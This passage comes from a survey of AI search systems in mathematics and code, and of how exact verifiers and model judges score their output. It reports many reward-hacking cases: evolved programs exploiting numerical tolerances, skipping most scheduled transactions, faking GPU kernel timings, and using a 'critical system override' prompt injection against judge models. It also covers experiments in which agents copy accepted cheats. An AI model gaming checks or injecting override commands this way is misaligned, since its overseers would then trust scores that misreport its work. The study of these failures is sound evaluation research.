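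One construction works for every prime p that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, and has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points. For p = 13, that is at most 697 of the grid's 2,197 points, with a line in each of the 183 directions. A computer can verify this for any single prime, but checking primes one at a time can't cover all of them. Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived a formula for the size and an informal proof. They compared the formula with the counted sizes at several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proof. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, then turned the argument into a formal proof that covers all primes of this kind.

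In four dimensions, the proof could not be checked automatically. Deep Think's argument involved elliptic curves, which made it too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts. The mathematicians checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The mathematical gain was also modest, because even in three dimensions the two largest terms of the formula were already known and the new construction improved only the remainder.

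### Finite structures inside larger proofs

When a theorem already connects a finite object to a general statement, the search only needs to find the object. Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025), in *AI as a research partner*, used AlphaEvolve this way on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing a result within a factor of 0.9883 of the best split is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no efficient algorithm can do it.

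Proofs of this kind rely on a "gadget", a small network that translates pieces of a problem already known to be hard into the new problem. AlphaEvolve found a gadget with 19 nodes in which some connections weigh 1,429 times as much as others. Using this gadget in the existing proof lowered the factor to 0.987.

Checking large gadgets by brute force was too slow for a search, so AlphaEvolve also evolved a checker that was eventually 10,000 times faster. Because the search could have introduced errors into this checker, Nagda and colleagues verified the final gadgets again with the original slow program. The theorem therefore relies on the original program's check, and the faster checker only had to guide the search.

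### Searching for formal proofs

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach from constructions to proofs. Its system, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, which volunteers and researchers had translated into Lean, and solved nine. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

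Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so its result can't show which incomplete proofs are more promising. The system therefore keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but still contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. An inexpensive language model ranks the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as in chess, to choose which sketches to develop further. The fitness score thus depends on a model's judgment, but the search succeeds only when a sketch has no gaps left and Lean accepts it.

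The judge gave high ratings to some bad sketches. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches from a sample of failed problems and found that the agent had often pushed the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when told not to. For several problems, the top sketches also relied on lemmas that the agent had invented but presented as established results. By ratings alone, these sketches would have looked like the best progress on the problem. Because every proof had to pass Lean's check to be accepted, the judge's errors wasted computing time but put no false theorem into the results.

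It is less clear that evolution was needed. The team retried the nine Erdős problems with a basic agent, which makes independent attempts and uses Lean's error messages to correct them, and it solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems but cost about twice as much on the others. This resembles the finding by Oved and colleagues that independent sampling often comes close to evolution at equal cost. The comparison used only problems the full agent had already solved, so it can't show whether the basic agent would have solved any of the other 344. Smaller language models solved none of the nine, so the strength of the model probably mattered more than the search method.

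The remaining errors were in the problem statements. The formal versions of two Erdős problems used ordinary density, and the agent's proofs showed that this was the wrong reading. After people corrected the statements to "lower density" in one case and "upper density" in the other, the agent solved those too. The agent also solved the real-valued version of one of the mathematician Ben Green's problems, and Green then explained that the complex-valued version was the intended challenge. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to that version, and the agent proved that it works.

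The OEIS statements needed extra checks because a language model had translated them into Lean. The agent had to prove that each formal definition reproduced the first few terms of its sequence before attempting the conjecture. People then reviewed the proofs, and the 44 are those whose statements they found to be correctly formalised and previously unproven.

An exact check can also come after a discovery. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formally proved, in Lean, all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems, using 258 lemmas and theorems in total. One of the papers answers a question from 1980. Another AI system, Aletheia, had solved the main case of that question in ordinary mathematical prose.

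### Verified quantum programs and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Ordinary computers can't simulate most quantum circuits with hundreds or thousands of qubits, so researchers can't check a candidate program by running it on test cases. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs instead. A researcher writes a Lean file that states what the program must do and how to measure its resource use, with gaps for the program, its resource use and the two proofs. Teams of AI agents fill the gaps. For most of the problems, resource use is the number of qubits times the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected machines.

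The agents can edit files in their workspace, so they could weaken the theorem they have to prove. A separate program therefore compares each submission with the frozen original and rejects any change to the statement, the definitions or the permitted axioms.

The verified programs reduced the computing resources needed for a simulation relevant to nuclear fusion 11.8-fold, for one in photochemistry 8.2-fold, and for one of an enzyme that breaks down medicines 2.5-fold. The reduction for computing the arcsine function was 290-fold, but most of it came before the proofs. The agents first restricted themselves to a type of circuit that a classical computer can check in seconds, which reduced the resources needed by a factor of about 260. Lifting the restriction and working in Lean saved another 11%.

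Agents still found loopholes. Some candidates exploited the way the specification counted Toffoli gates but didn't improve the circuit. Researchers and agent teams closed these loopholes by revising the specification. A specification can also rule out good answers. For example, to match the earlier work, the photochemistry specification required correct behaviour on every input state, including physically impossible ones.

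Shirobokov and colleagues also cite an important computer-checked result from October 2026. The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n, and computer scientists had used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. Anthropic disproved the hypothesis by publishing an AI-generated algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, a number that grows more slowly than exponentially, together with a formalisation in Lean. OpenAI published its own AI-generated refutation, dated 25 October.

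### How much of this is evolution

Later work has kept the exact verifier more consistently than it has kept evolutionary search.

| Work | What the final check covers | How the search picks what to build on |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch's cap sets | Every triple of vectors | Evolution on the size of the set |
| AlphaEvolve's constructions | The finished object | Evolution on a computed score |
| EinsteinArena and the Station | The finished object | Agents decide, after reading one another's results |
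| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | A complete Lean proof | Evolution on a model's ratings |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent | A complete Lean proof | Independent attempts, each revising its own work |
| Verified quantum programs | Lean proofs of correctness and cost | Agent teams decide, often starting from the cheapest verified program |

New quantum teams can still build on earlier work by starting from the best verified solution on a shared wiki. Teams also exchange unproved ideas in scheduled conferences. Once both the wiki and the conferences were available, 61% of the cost reduction in the three scientific simulations came from ideas within a team, 24% from conferences and 15% from other teams' wiki entries and Lean files. *OEIS Open* (2026) tests agents on the same kind of conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus, but without a shared population. It gives a simple tool-using agent a budget of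 typically $50 per conjecture.

The reliability of these results is evidence that exact verifiers work, but only weak evidence that selecting by score does. Evolution may still be useful, but a search that used AlphaEvolve's loop with a model judge in place of its evaluator would lose the exact checking that the successes have in common.

### Whether the results matter

Davis thought the mathematics behind the earlier 592 spheres looked more fruitful than the addition of a 593rd. In one of the two papers he had in mind, the 592-sphere record takes up one paragraph of a 26-page study of geometric symmetry. Geometers have since paid some attention to the machine records. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) calls the use of AI in such searches "particularly intriguing" and cites AlphaEvolve and EinsteinArena, though it credits other work with new bounds in seven different dimensions,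 including dimension 11. This attention is a partial answer to Davis, but the Station's structural theorems are a better one because they concern why configurations exist and could help people find more.

Weeks after the AlphaEvolve announcement, a team using FICO Xpress, a conventional optimisation program, beat several other early AlphaEvolve records, including ones on circle packing, according to the Berlin research institute ZIB. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians behind the 67-problem study, told Quanta Magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the study's results with a few months' work. His team's achievement was getting comparable results in a day or two, often in fields outside its expertise.

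The most interesting result of a search may also be something its evaluator didn't measure. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to look for pairs of permutations with a large d-invariant, using an exact score that rewarded large values. When they read the winning code, they noticed that it became very short if the number of permuted items was a power of two, and that it produced high-dimensional cubes that nobody had known were there.

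Davis also wrote that there was "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve would be useful in science outside mathematics. Novikov and colleagues have since reported quantum circuits with a tenth of the previous error and a 30% reduction in one type of DNA-sequencing error. These results weaken the objection, but they rest on measured performance rather than exact checks.

### Expert advice and failed attempts

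Much of the judgment that the evaluator lacks comes from the person who writes the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when a specialist in the problem used it. They tested a small hint on Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, in a plane with q² points. Without the hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only on the order of q log q points. When they told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later matched it. For q = 10,000, q^(3/2) is a million points, while q log q is about 92,000.

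The search was given the right answer as a target, but not told how to build such a set. This hint doesn't weaken the check on the result, but it weakens the claim that the search found the set unaided, because nobody could give the same hint on an open problem.

In 2025 Davis complained that Google DeepMind had published only the 13 problems, out of more than 50 tried, on which AlphaEvolve set a record, and had said very little about the human time and computing involved. The 67-problem study largely answers the first complaint and partly answers the second. Unpublished failures remain a problem for the field. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the study, told Quanta Magazine that there are "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

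The reported costs are similarly incomplete. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem solved, and acknowledge that this leaves out the cost of running the agent on the problems it didn't solve. An estimate of the price of a new theorem has to include those 344 failures, because nobody knew in advance which nine problems the agent would solve.

### Whether the results are new

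An exact verifier does not check a result against what people have already proved. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional Kakeya set passed the verifier's checks, but the mathematicians found by reading that it matched a published construction almost everywhere, although nobody had shown AlphaEvolve that paper.

In January 2026 Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728, working from an answer by GPT-5.2 Pro. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents the result as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously. That claim depends on a search by a contributor to the problems website known for tracking down older solutions, who found none. The search was needed because Lean would have accepted the proof even if the problem had already been solved.

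A database label saying that a problem is open is weaker evidence than a dedicated literature search. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) examines a project that screened 700 Erdős problems listed as open and reported 13 successes. Some of the 13 were solutions already in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were still open. The survey concludes that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs.

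Even the size of an improvement can depend on how well someone has read the literature. Lean certified the cost of the new circuit for the enzyme simulation, but Shirobokov and colleagues had to find the right baseline to compare it with. The best published cost was 2.26 × 10¹², about five times that of the new circuit. They updated the old method with later published improvements and adjusted it to their slightly broader task, which lowered the baseline to 1.09 × 10¹² and the improvement to 2.5-fold.

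## How search exploited programmed evaluators

A program can score candidates exactly and still compute something other than what people wanted. A search that selects candidates by score tends to find such differences. Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly while working on 67 mathematical problems and called it a "cheating phenomenon", although they had written most of the evaluators themselves as ordinary code.

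### Loopholes in numerical checks

The first problem was to find a function that makes a certain integral as large as possible relative to the function's size. Computers usually estimate an integral by measuring the function's height at many points and adding up the results. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always arrived at a highly irregular one that exploited this estimate. For example, suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 consists of 1,000 spikes of height 1, each centred on a measured point and a hundredth as wide as the gap between points. The computer would estimate the area as about 1, when it is really about 0.01.

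The mathematicians noticed the false scores because they exceeded 0.411, a proven upper bound on the true maximum. Many open problems have no proven limit so close to the record, so a false score on one of these could be mistaken for a breakthrough. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, whose integrals a program can compute exactly.

Another loophole came from the tolerance in a distance check. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Tao (2025), in the blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explains that the first evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices in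 almost the same spot, so the evaluator counted their distances from the other vertices as equal.

The revised score scales the polygon to a fixed diameter, then divides the mismatch between distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side. If two neighbouring vertices are a millionth of the diameter apart, this multiplies the mismatch by a trillion. Under the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four. Erdős's question is still open, and the apparent counterexamples were entirely due to the tolerance.

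The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor of width one. AlphaEvolve proposes a path as a list of positions and rotations. The evaluator starts with a shape that fills the corridor and removes every part that would leave the corridor during the motion. Checking only the listed positions would leave a loophole, because the shape could cut through the corner between two of them. The mathematicians therefore counted only the parts they could prove stay inside the corridor throughout the motion.

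Conservative scoring of this kind slightly undervalues good candidates. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, AlphaEvolve's best sofa had a proven volume of 1.81, while the team estimated its volume at 1.84. The proven volume still exceeded the team's estimates for the two earlier designs, which were 1.74 and 1.77.

Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic. With interval arithmetic, the computer tracks a range guaranteed to contain each number and scores the candidate by the least favourable end of that range. Both methods are slower than ordinary decimal arithmetic. In one problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues weighed a fast but exploitable decimal check against a slower one that used exact fractions. Other fixes were specific to one problem. When searching for cylinders that all touch one another, they required the contacts to lie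 inside a cube of side 100, because the search could use nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors. For a problem about the size of polynomials on a circle, they used a moderately fine grid of sample points during the search and rechecked the results on a finer one. According to Tao, designing an evaluator that resists exploitation takes "a non-trivial amount of human effort".

A program can also score well without any trick while failing to do what the prompt asked. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the prompt asked for a construction that works for every grid size, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found a program that gives the best tiling for every perfect square but performs inconsistently on other sizes.

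### Cheap language models inside a task

Georgiev and colleagues also tried two artificial games in which the evolved programs could query other language models. In the first, a program had to identify hidden mathematical functions. It earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It spent 1 unit each time it evaluated the function at a point and 10 each time it sent a simple question to a model that had the answer. Scoring each program took hundreds of these questions, so the team could afford only a very cheap model.

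The cheap model had instructions never to reveal the function. AlphaEvolve found ways of phrasing questions that sometimes made the model name it anyway. The model might reply, for example, that it was straightforward to decide whether 1/(x + 6) is periodic. From then on, the best programs were those that got the model to reveal the function fastest. The team restricted the replies to "yes" and "no", and counted anything else as "yes". That stopped the leak, but the model still often gave wrong answers about the more complicated functions.

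The second game was a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors hiding prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

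AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the models mishandled questions of the form "If I were to ask you whether P is true, would you say yes?" Simpler wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed attacking the simulation itself, and its later questions told the guards to drop their roles. The winning version averaged the full $110 by claiming that "a critical system override" was in effect and ordering the guard to answer as a truth-teller.

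The evaluator had marked down a correct solution and given a perfect score to one that would fail against guards who really lie. The errors came from the models' replies, not from the evaluator's arithmetic. A model judge that reads a research paper is open to the same kind of attack, because it receives the paper as text alongside its instructions.

### The scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions

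These anecdotes don't show how often a search finds a loophole. Two IBM Research papers from autumn 2026 provide counts. The first, *Evolution or Illusion?*, tested three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks often used in the field's papers. Each method had 40 independent runs per task and 200 steps per run, for a total of 600 runs and 120,000 candidates. All runs used gpt-5-mini as the language model.

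In one task, a program has to order three workloads of 100 database transactions each so that they finish quickly. The score is 1,000,000 divided by one more than the makespan, the total time the schedules take. The evaluator rejects repeated and invalid entries but doesn't check for missing transactions. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. Its makespan was 46, which gave it a score of 21,277, over four times any earlier result.

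OpenEvolve's best program ranked first on the official score, with 4,973, by leaving out about 45 of the 300 transactions, more than any other program. EvoX's best program was the only one that scheduled all 300, and it ranked last with 4,386.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the exploit, so a single run would have had about a 5% chance of finding it, and three runs about a 15% chance. Papers usually report one run and sometimes up to three, so most would have missed the flaw and published an ordinary-looking score from a faulty evaluator. The lack of reported exploits on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark is sound.

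The exploit can also distort averages. AdaEvolve averaged 4,766 per run, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, and AdaEvolve's lead came entirely from the exploit.

The first paper left these programs in its rankings to stay comparable with earlier work. In the second, Oved and colleagues audited the same 600 runs. To avoid re-running every candidate, they went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if its score would beat the best valid score so far. They had to re-run about six programs per run instead of 200. They compared each evolutionary method with independent sampling, in which the same model writes 8,000 programs from the task description alone.

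| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on evolution's score relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve fell from 5.06 times to 1.02 times |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | Plans that send no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 | EvoX fell from 1.08 times to 1.05 times |
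| PRISM (serving language models) | Programs that answer 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because a check on the success rate had already removed them |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 | None |

The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks validate the finished object, and the audit found no exploits in them. The other three evaluators missed something a person would consider basic to the job. PRISM had by far the most exploits, but they did no damage because someone checked the success rate.

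The misstated prices were harder to find than the missing transactions. Cloudcast's simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data in the program's own output, so a program could lower the calculated cost by supplying false data. Running the program again produces the same false price, so the audit found the problem only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

Rejecting the winning program isn't always enough, because the runner-up may use the same exploit. In the worst scheduling run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. Oved and colleagues had to drop three scheduling runs from the comparison because the exploit filled the whole upper part of each run's archive.

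### Evolution against sampling after the audit

The second paper mainly aimed to compare the methods when both used the same number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Because evolutionary prompts contain earlier programs, each candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. Earlier comparisons had usually given both methods the same number of candidates, which let evolution use nearly six times as many tokens.

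With tokens matched and the exploits removed, evolution kept a lead of more than 5% over sampling in only three comparisons, all on the Heilbronn problem, where it led by 23% to 28%. Matching tokens lowered evolution's average score from 1.09 to 1.07 times that of sampling, a smaller change than the title of the paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, might suggest. Removing the exploit lowered AdaEvolve's scheduling result from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of sampling. Before the audit, this result was 5.06 whether or not tokens were matched, because the search had found the exploit early, using few tokens. A researcher who matched the budgets but never ran the winning program would therefore still have reported a fivefold advantage.

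The comparison favours sampling because it stops where the pool of independent samples runs out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, and so uses only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Evolution was still improving at that point, while sampling had levelled off on most tasks. The result also depends on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution scored 30% higher than sampling on average across the three engineering tasks, and between 53% and 59% higher on Cloudcast. Evolution may still be useful, but an unaudited lead is poor evidence that it is.

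All 118 of Gemini's winning schedulers placed every transaction. Only three of 120 failed to do so with gpt-5-mini, so the difference is too small to show that Gemini is less prone to the exploit. The audit covered only known kinds of fault, so its counts are minimums.

### GPU kernels that skipped the work

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia chips. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, a standard software library. Outside readers tested the kernels and couldn't reproduce the gains. Sakana admitted that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver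 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). The company credited a reader with the discovery, apologised, and said it had since made the evaluator more robust.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a fault of this kind in KernelBench, a popular benchmark. The evaluator ran a trusted reference program, then ran the new kernel and compared the two outputs. The new kernel could receive the block of memory that the reference had just used, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the output would pass, and it would look fast because it had done less work. The fix was to run the new kernel first.

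That fix removes one loophole out of many. Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some return stored outputs for particular inputs or rely on assumptions about a network's weights. The paper introduces a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, that tests each kernel with several starting states and input configurations. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes the fault as a gap between the claim that a kernel works for every input of the permitted shapes and an evaluator that tried only a few of those inputs.

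Exploits remained common in later work. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that its checks flagged 589 kernels, or 14.5% of AI agents' submissions. The largest group, 259 kernels, did the arithmetic at lower precision and converted the result back so that it passed. Another 134 replaced the function that measures running time with one that reported a shorter time. A further 100 moved work to a part of the chip's schedule that the timer did not record, and 67 saved the right answers during the correctness check and returned them during the timed run.

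A low-precision kernel still does the computation and might suit some users, while a kernel that tampers with the clock is worthless. An evaluator that checks only the answer and the reported time scores both as if they were legitimate improvements.

*CompoundingKernel* (2026) gives some idea of how often faulty kernels still pass a stricter test. A kernel must pass the benchmark's own correctness test on every workload before it enters the archive. A second check then runs record-setting kernels on sizes the benchmark never uses and on inputs with extreme values. Of the new records checked by 11 November 2026, 95.9% passed and 1.8% were not robust. That rate is low, but these were the fastest kernels found so far, and without the second check the search would have built on them and they would have been published.

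### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker leaves no comparable room for a false proof, but someone still has to write the statement to be proved. In the density problems and Green's problem, described earlier, an agent correctly proved statements that nobody had meant to pose. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which presents an open library of unsolved problems written in Lean, calls such statements misformalisations and sorts them by where the error began. The original may be clear but the Lean translation wrong. The original may be accurate but lack a detail, which seems to be what happened with "density". Or the original author may have written something other than what they intended. Errors in the original are the hardest for a Lean expert to fix, because fixing them takes knowledge of the mathematics.

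Erdős problem 728 was vague enough to cause this kind of trouble. An earlier proof than the Lean proof already described had settled one version of the problem, but according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, it wasn't clear whether Erdős had intended that version. The checker could not have resolved this, because both readings are legitimate mathematics.

Mistakes in translating problems into Lean are a bigger difficulty when a prover searches over many problems. A prover that tries hundreds of statements succeeds most often on the easy ones, and a translation mistake can make a famous open problem easy. Misstated problems are therefore likely to be more common among the problems it solves than in the original list. Each time the agent solved an Erdős problem, Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture, which focused the experts' effort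 on the problems more likely to be misstated.

Other projects review the statements in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) took 50 of its 68 conjectures from the *Formal Conjectures* library. For the 17 problems the library didn't cover, an author read every machine-translated statement to confirm that it matched the original. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses a language model to sort defects in existing Lean benchmarks. One category is for problems that were ambiguous or false before anyone translated them, and the model must flag a case for review whenever its confidence is low.

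The exploits can help reveal faults in problem statements and benchmarks. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* periodically run AI provers on the library, and a proof either solves a problem or exposes a faulty statement that needs revision. Repeated attempts to formalise Erdős problem 978 led people to refine the original question. The IBM team says of its scheduler that forty runs exposed a fault in the benchmark that one run would probably have missed.

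### Copying a cheat that passed

An exploit can spread through a search by inheritance, and it may also spread when models imitate the successful programs in a prompt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied imitation in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and only code that the instructions forbade could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

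When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared file of their members' earlier code, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of pasting a teammate's.

Labelling a cheat as failed only partly deterred agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that the file nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but much less once the file had marked a cheat as accepted. After one warning, 82% of agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat was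 unlabelled.

Much of the effect seems to come from a single sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of team members cheated, and Vaid traced this to that sentence. Of 68 agents working alone with the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members without it.

These experiments used teams of agents rather than an evolutionary archive, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Every problem also had a faulty test that code could not pass without cheating, which is a stronger incentive to cheat than most searches offer. Results differed widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In a second round of the network experiment, on a new problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

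Vaid's setup still resembles evolutionary search closely enough to matter. The prompts in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve present high-scoring programs as examples to improve on, which is at least as strong an endorsement as the word "accepted". If models treat these examples as Vaid's agents treated the shared file, then someone who discovers an exploit halfway through a run should delete it and its descendants from the archive, because marking them as invalid would leave the method visible to the model.

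### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists precautions for people who write evaluators for AlphaEvolve. They should scan each program for functions that could inspect or alter its surroundings, and confirm that the code outside the editable section hasn't changed. They should run the program twice on the same input to check that the outputs match, and be suspicious if it finishes in microseconds. They should keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see. After the search, they should test the winning programs on held-out data.

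Testing on held-out inputs would have exposed kernels that stored their answers. The timing rule would need adjusting, because legitimate kernels can also finish in microseconds. A better threshold is the fastest time the hardware could achieve. *SOL-ExecBench* compares kernels with such limits.

The same precautions would probably have missed the scheduler's flaw. It would have scheduled one transaction and skipped the rest on new workloads too, identically on every run. The false Cloudcast prices would go undetected for the same reason. Held-out data tests whether a program scores as well on new inputs under the same evaluator, so it doesn't help when the evaluator fails to check a requirement.

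The clustered polygon vertices would also have passed. Google Cloud warns about exploits that use "floating-point edge cases", but the remedies it lists beside that warning are fixed random seeds and held-out data, which do not tighten a loose tolerance. The list omits the exact and interval arithmetic that Tao recommends.

A separate guide from Google Cloud tells users to test whether a solution satisfies its constraints. That would have caught the scheduler's exploit if someone had written down the constraint that every transaction must run. The guide also advises treating even hard constraints as soft penalties, which is risky if the penalty is too small. It suggests scores of −10,000 or −100,000 for failures. Replacing the exploit's score of 21,277 with −10,000 would have eliminated it, but subtracting 10,000 would have left 11,277, still more than twice the score of the best complete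 schedule. *Reward hacking prevention* recommends raising the penalty when programs ignore a constraint, but users first have to notice the problem.

Reading the winning program may catch more cheating than running it on further tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a set of programming tasks in which agents could easily cheat by hard-coding the answers or editing the test files. They compared held-out tests, a language model that judged whether the agent had cheated, and a detector for edited files. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and the held-out tests added very little. Vaid's result, in which the reviewer approved one cheat in 172, also suggests that reading the program works well. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* also include a language model that reads the code.

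A model judge can thus help protect a programmed score from exploits, since many are obvious to anyone who reads the code. But the searches in these three studies did not select programs for getting past a reader. Once a reader's approval helps a program survive, the reader becomes part of the evaluator, and selection also favors programs that exploit the reader's mistakes.

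## How well model judges recognise good research before anyone optimises against them

A language model can often tell whether a program cheats by reading it. Telling a promising research idea from a weak one is harder, because an idea usually has no faulty line of code and experts disagree about which ideas are good. Any search that selects ideas by a model's judgments starts from how well the model judges ordinary ideas, which nobody has tuned to score well. Most researchers have measured this against human experts, and a few against what happened later, either in the published literature or when someone carried the ideas out.

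### Judges that roughly match experts

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes research proposals for machine-learning problems. To test whether a model could be trusted to score its output, Liu and colleagues had two experts rate 50 proposals from nine systems on qualities such as clarity, soundness and likely impact. Five language models rated proposals on the same qualities. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, and the best three models' scores correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. Liu and colleagues conclude that model judges are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

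The comparison slightly favours the judges, because the average of two experts' scores contains less random error than one expert's scores. If two experts correlate at 0.56, a third who agrees with each of them equally well should correlate at about 0.63 with their average. By the same arithmetic, the three judges would correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.52 with a single expert. The judges probably agreed with the experts slightly less than another expert would have, though 50 proposals are too few to be sure.

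The judges also agreed closely with one another, each correlating at 0.67 to 0.78 with the average of the other four. Averaging explains some of this agreement, but the agreement also suggests that the judges share opinions the experts don't hold. If so, adding more judges of the same kind wouldn't help much, as in Iyengar's tests.

Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, asked models to write long-term research proposals from the titles of grants awarded by the US National Science Foundation. They compared each proposal with a reference that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the funded project's abstract, outcomes and papers. SciJudge, a model trained to predict citations, judged which proposal was likely to have more impact, and GPT-5.1 judged which was more original. Two researchers then judged 33 of these pairs.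 SciJudge agreed with them 76.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 72.4%. The researchers agreed with each other 80.0% of the time on impact and 86.7% on originality, but they had only 15 pairs in common, so one different answer would have moved either figure by almost seven points.

Many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. Some of the proposals came from GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, and in the full test the judges preferred the reference to GPT-4.1's proposal 96% of the time on impact and 88% on originality. If the two researchers had a similar preference, a judge that always picked the reference would also have agreed with them often. GPT-5.1 had also written the references, which could have biased its verdicts.

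A third favourable study, *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026), had models look for solutions to research problems through analogies with other fields. A model judge rated over half of these solutions as novel, compared with 22% to 38% for the strongest alternative method. People who compared random pairs from the two methods also found the analogical solution more novel 78% of the time. Shen and colleagues report that the judge's novelty scores matched human ratings about as well as people matched each other. The human preference supports the judge's result that analogical solutions are more novel on average. Comparing averages is easier than finding the single best solution, because errors on individual solutions tend to cancel out.

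### Judges that prefer model-written ideas

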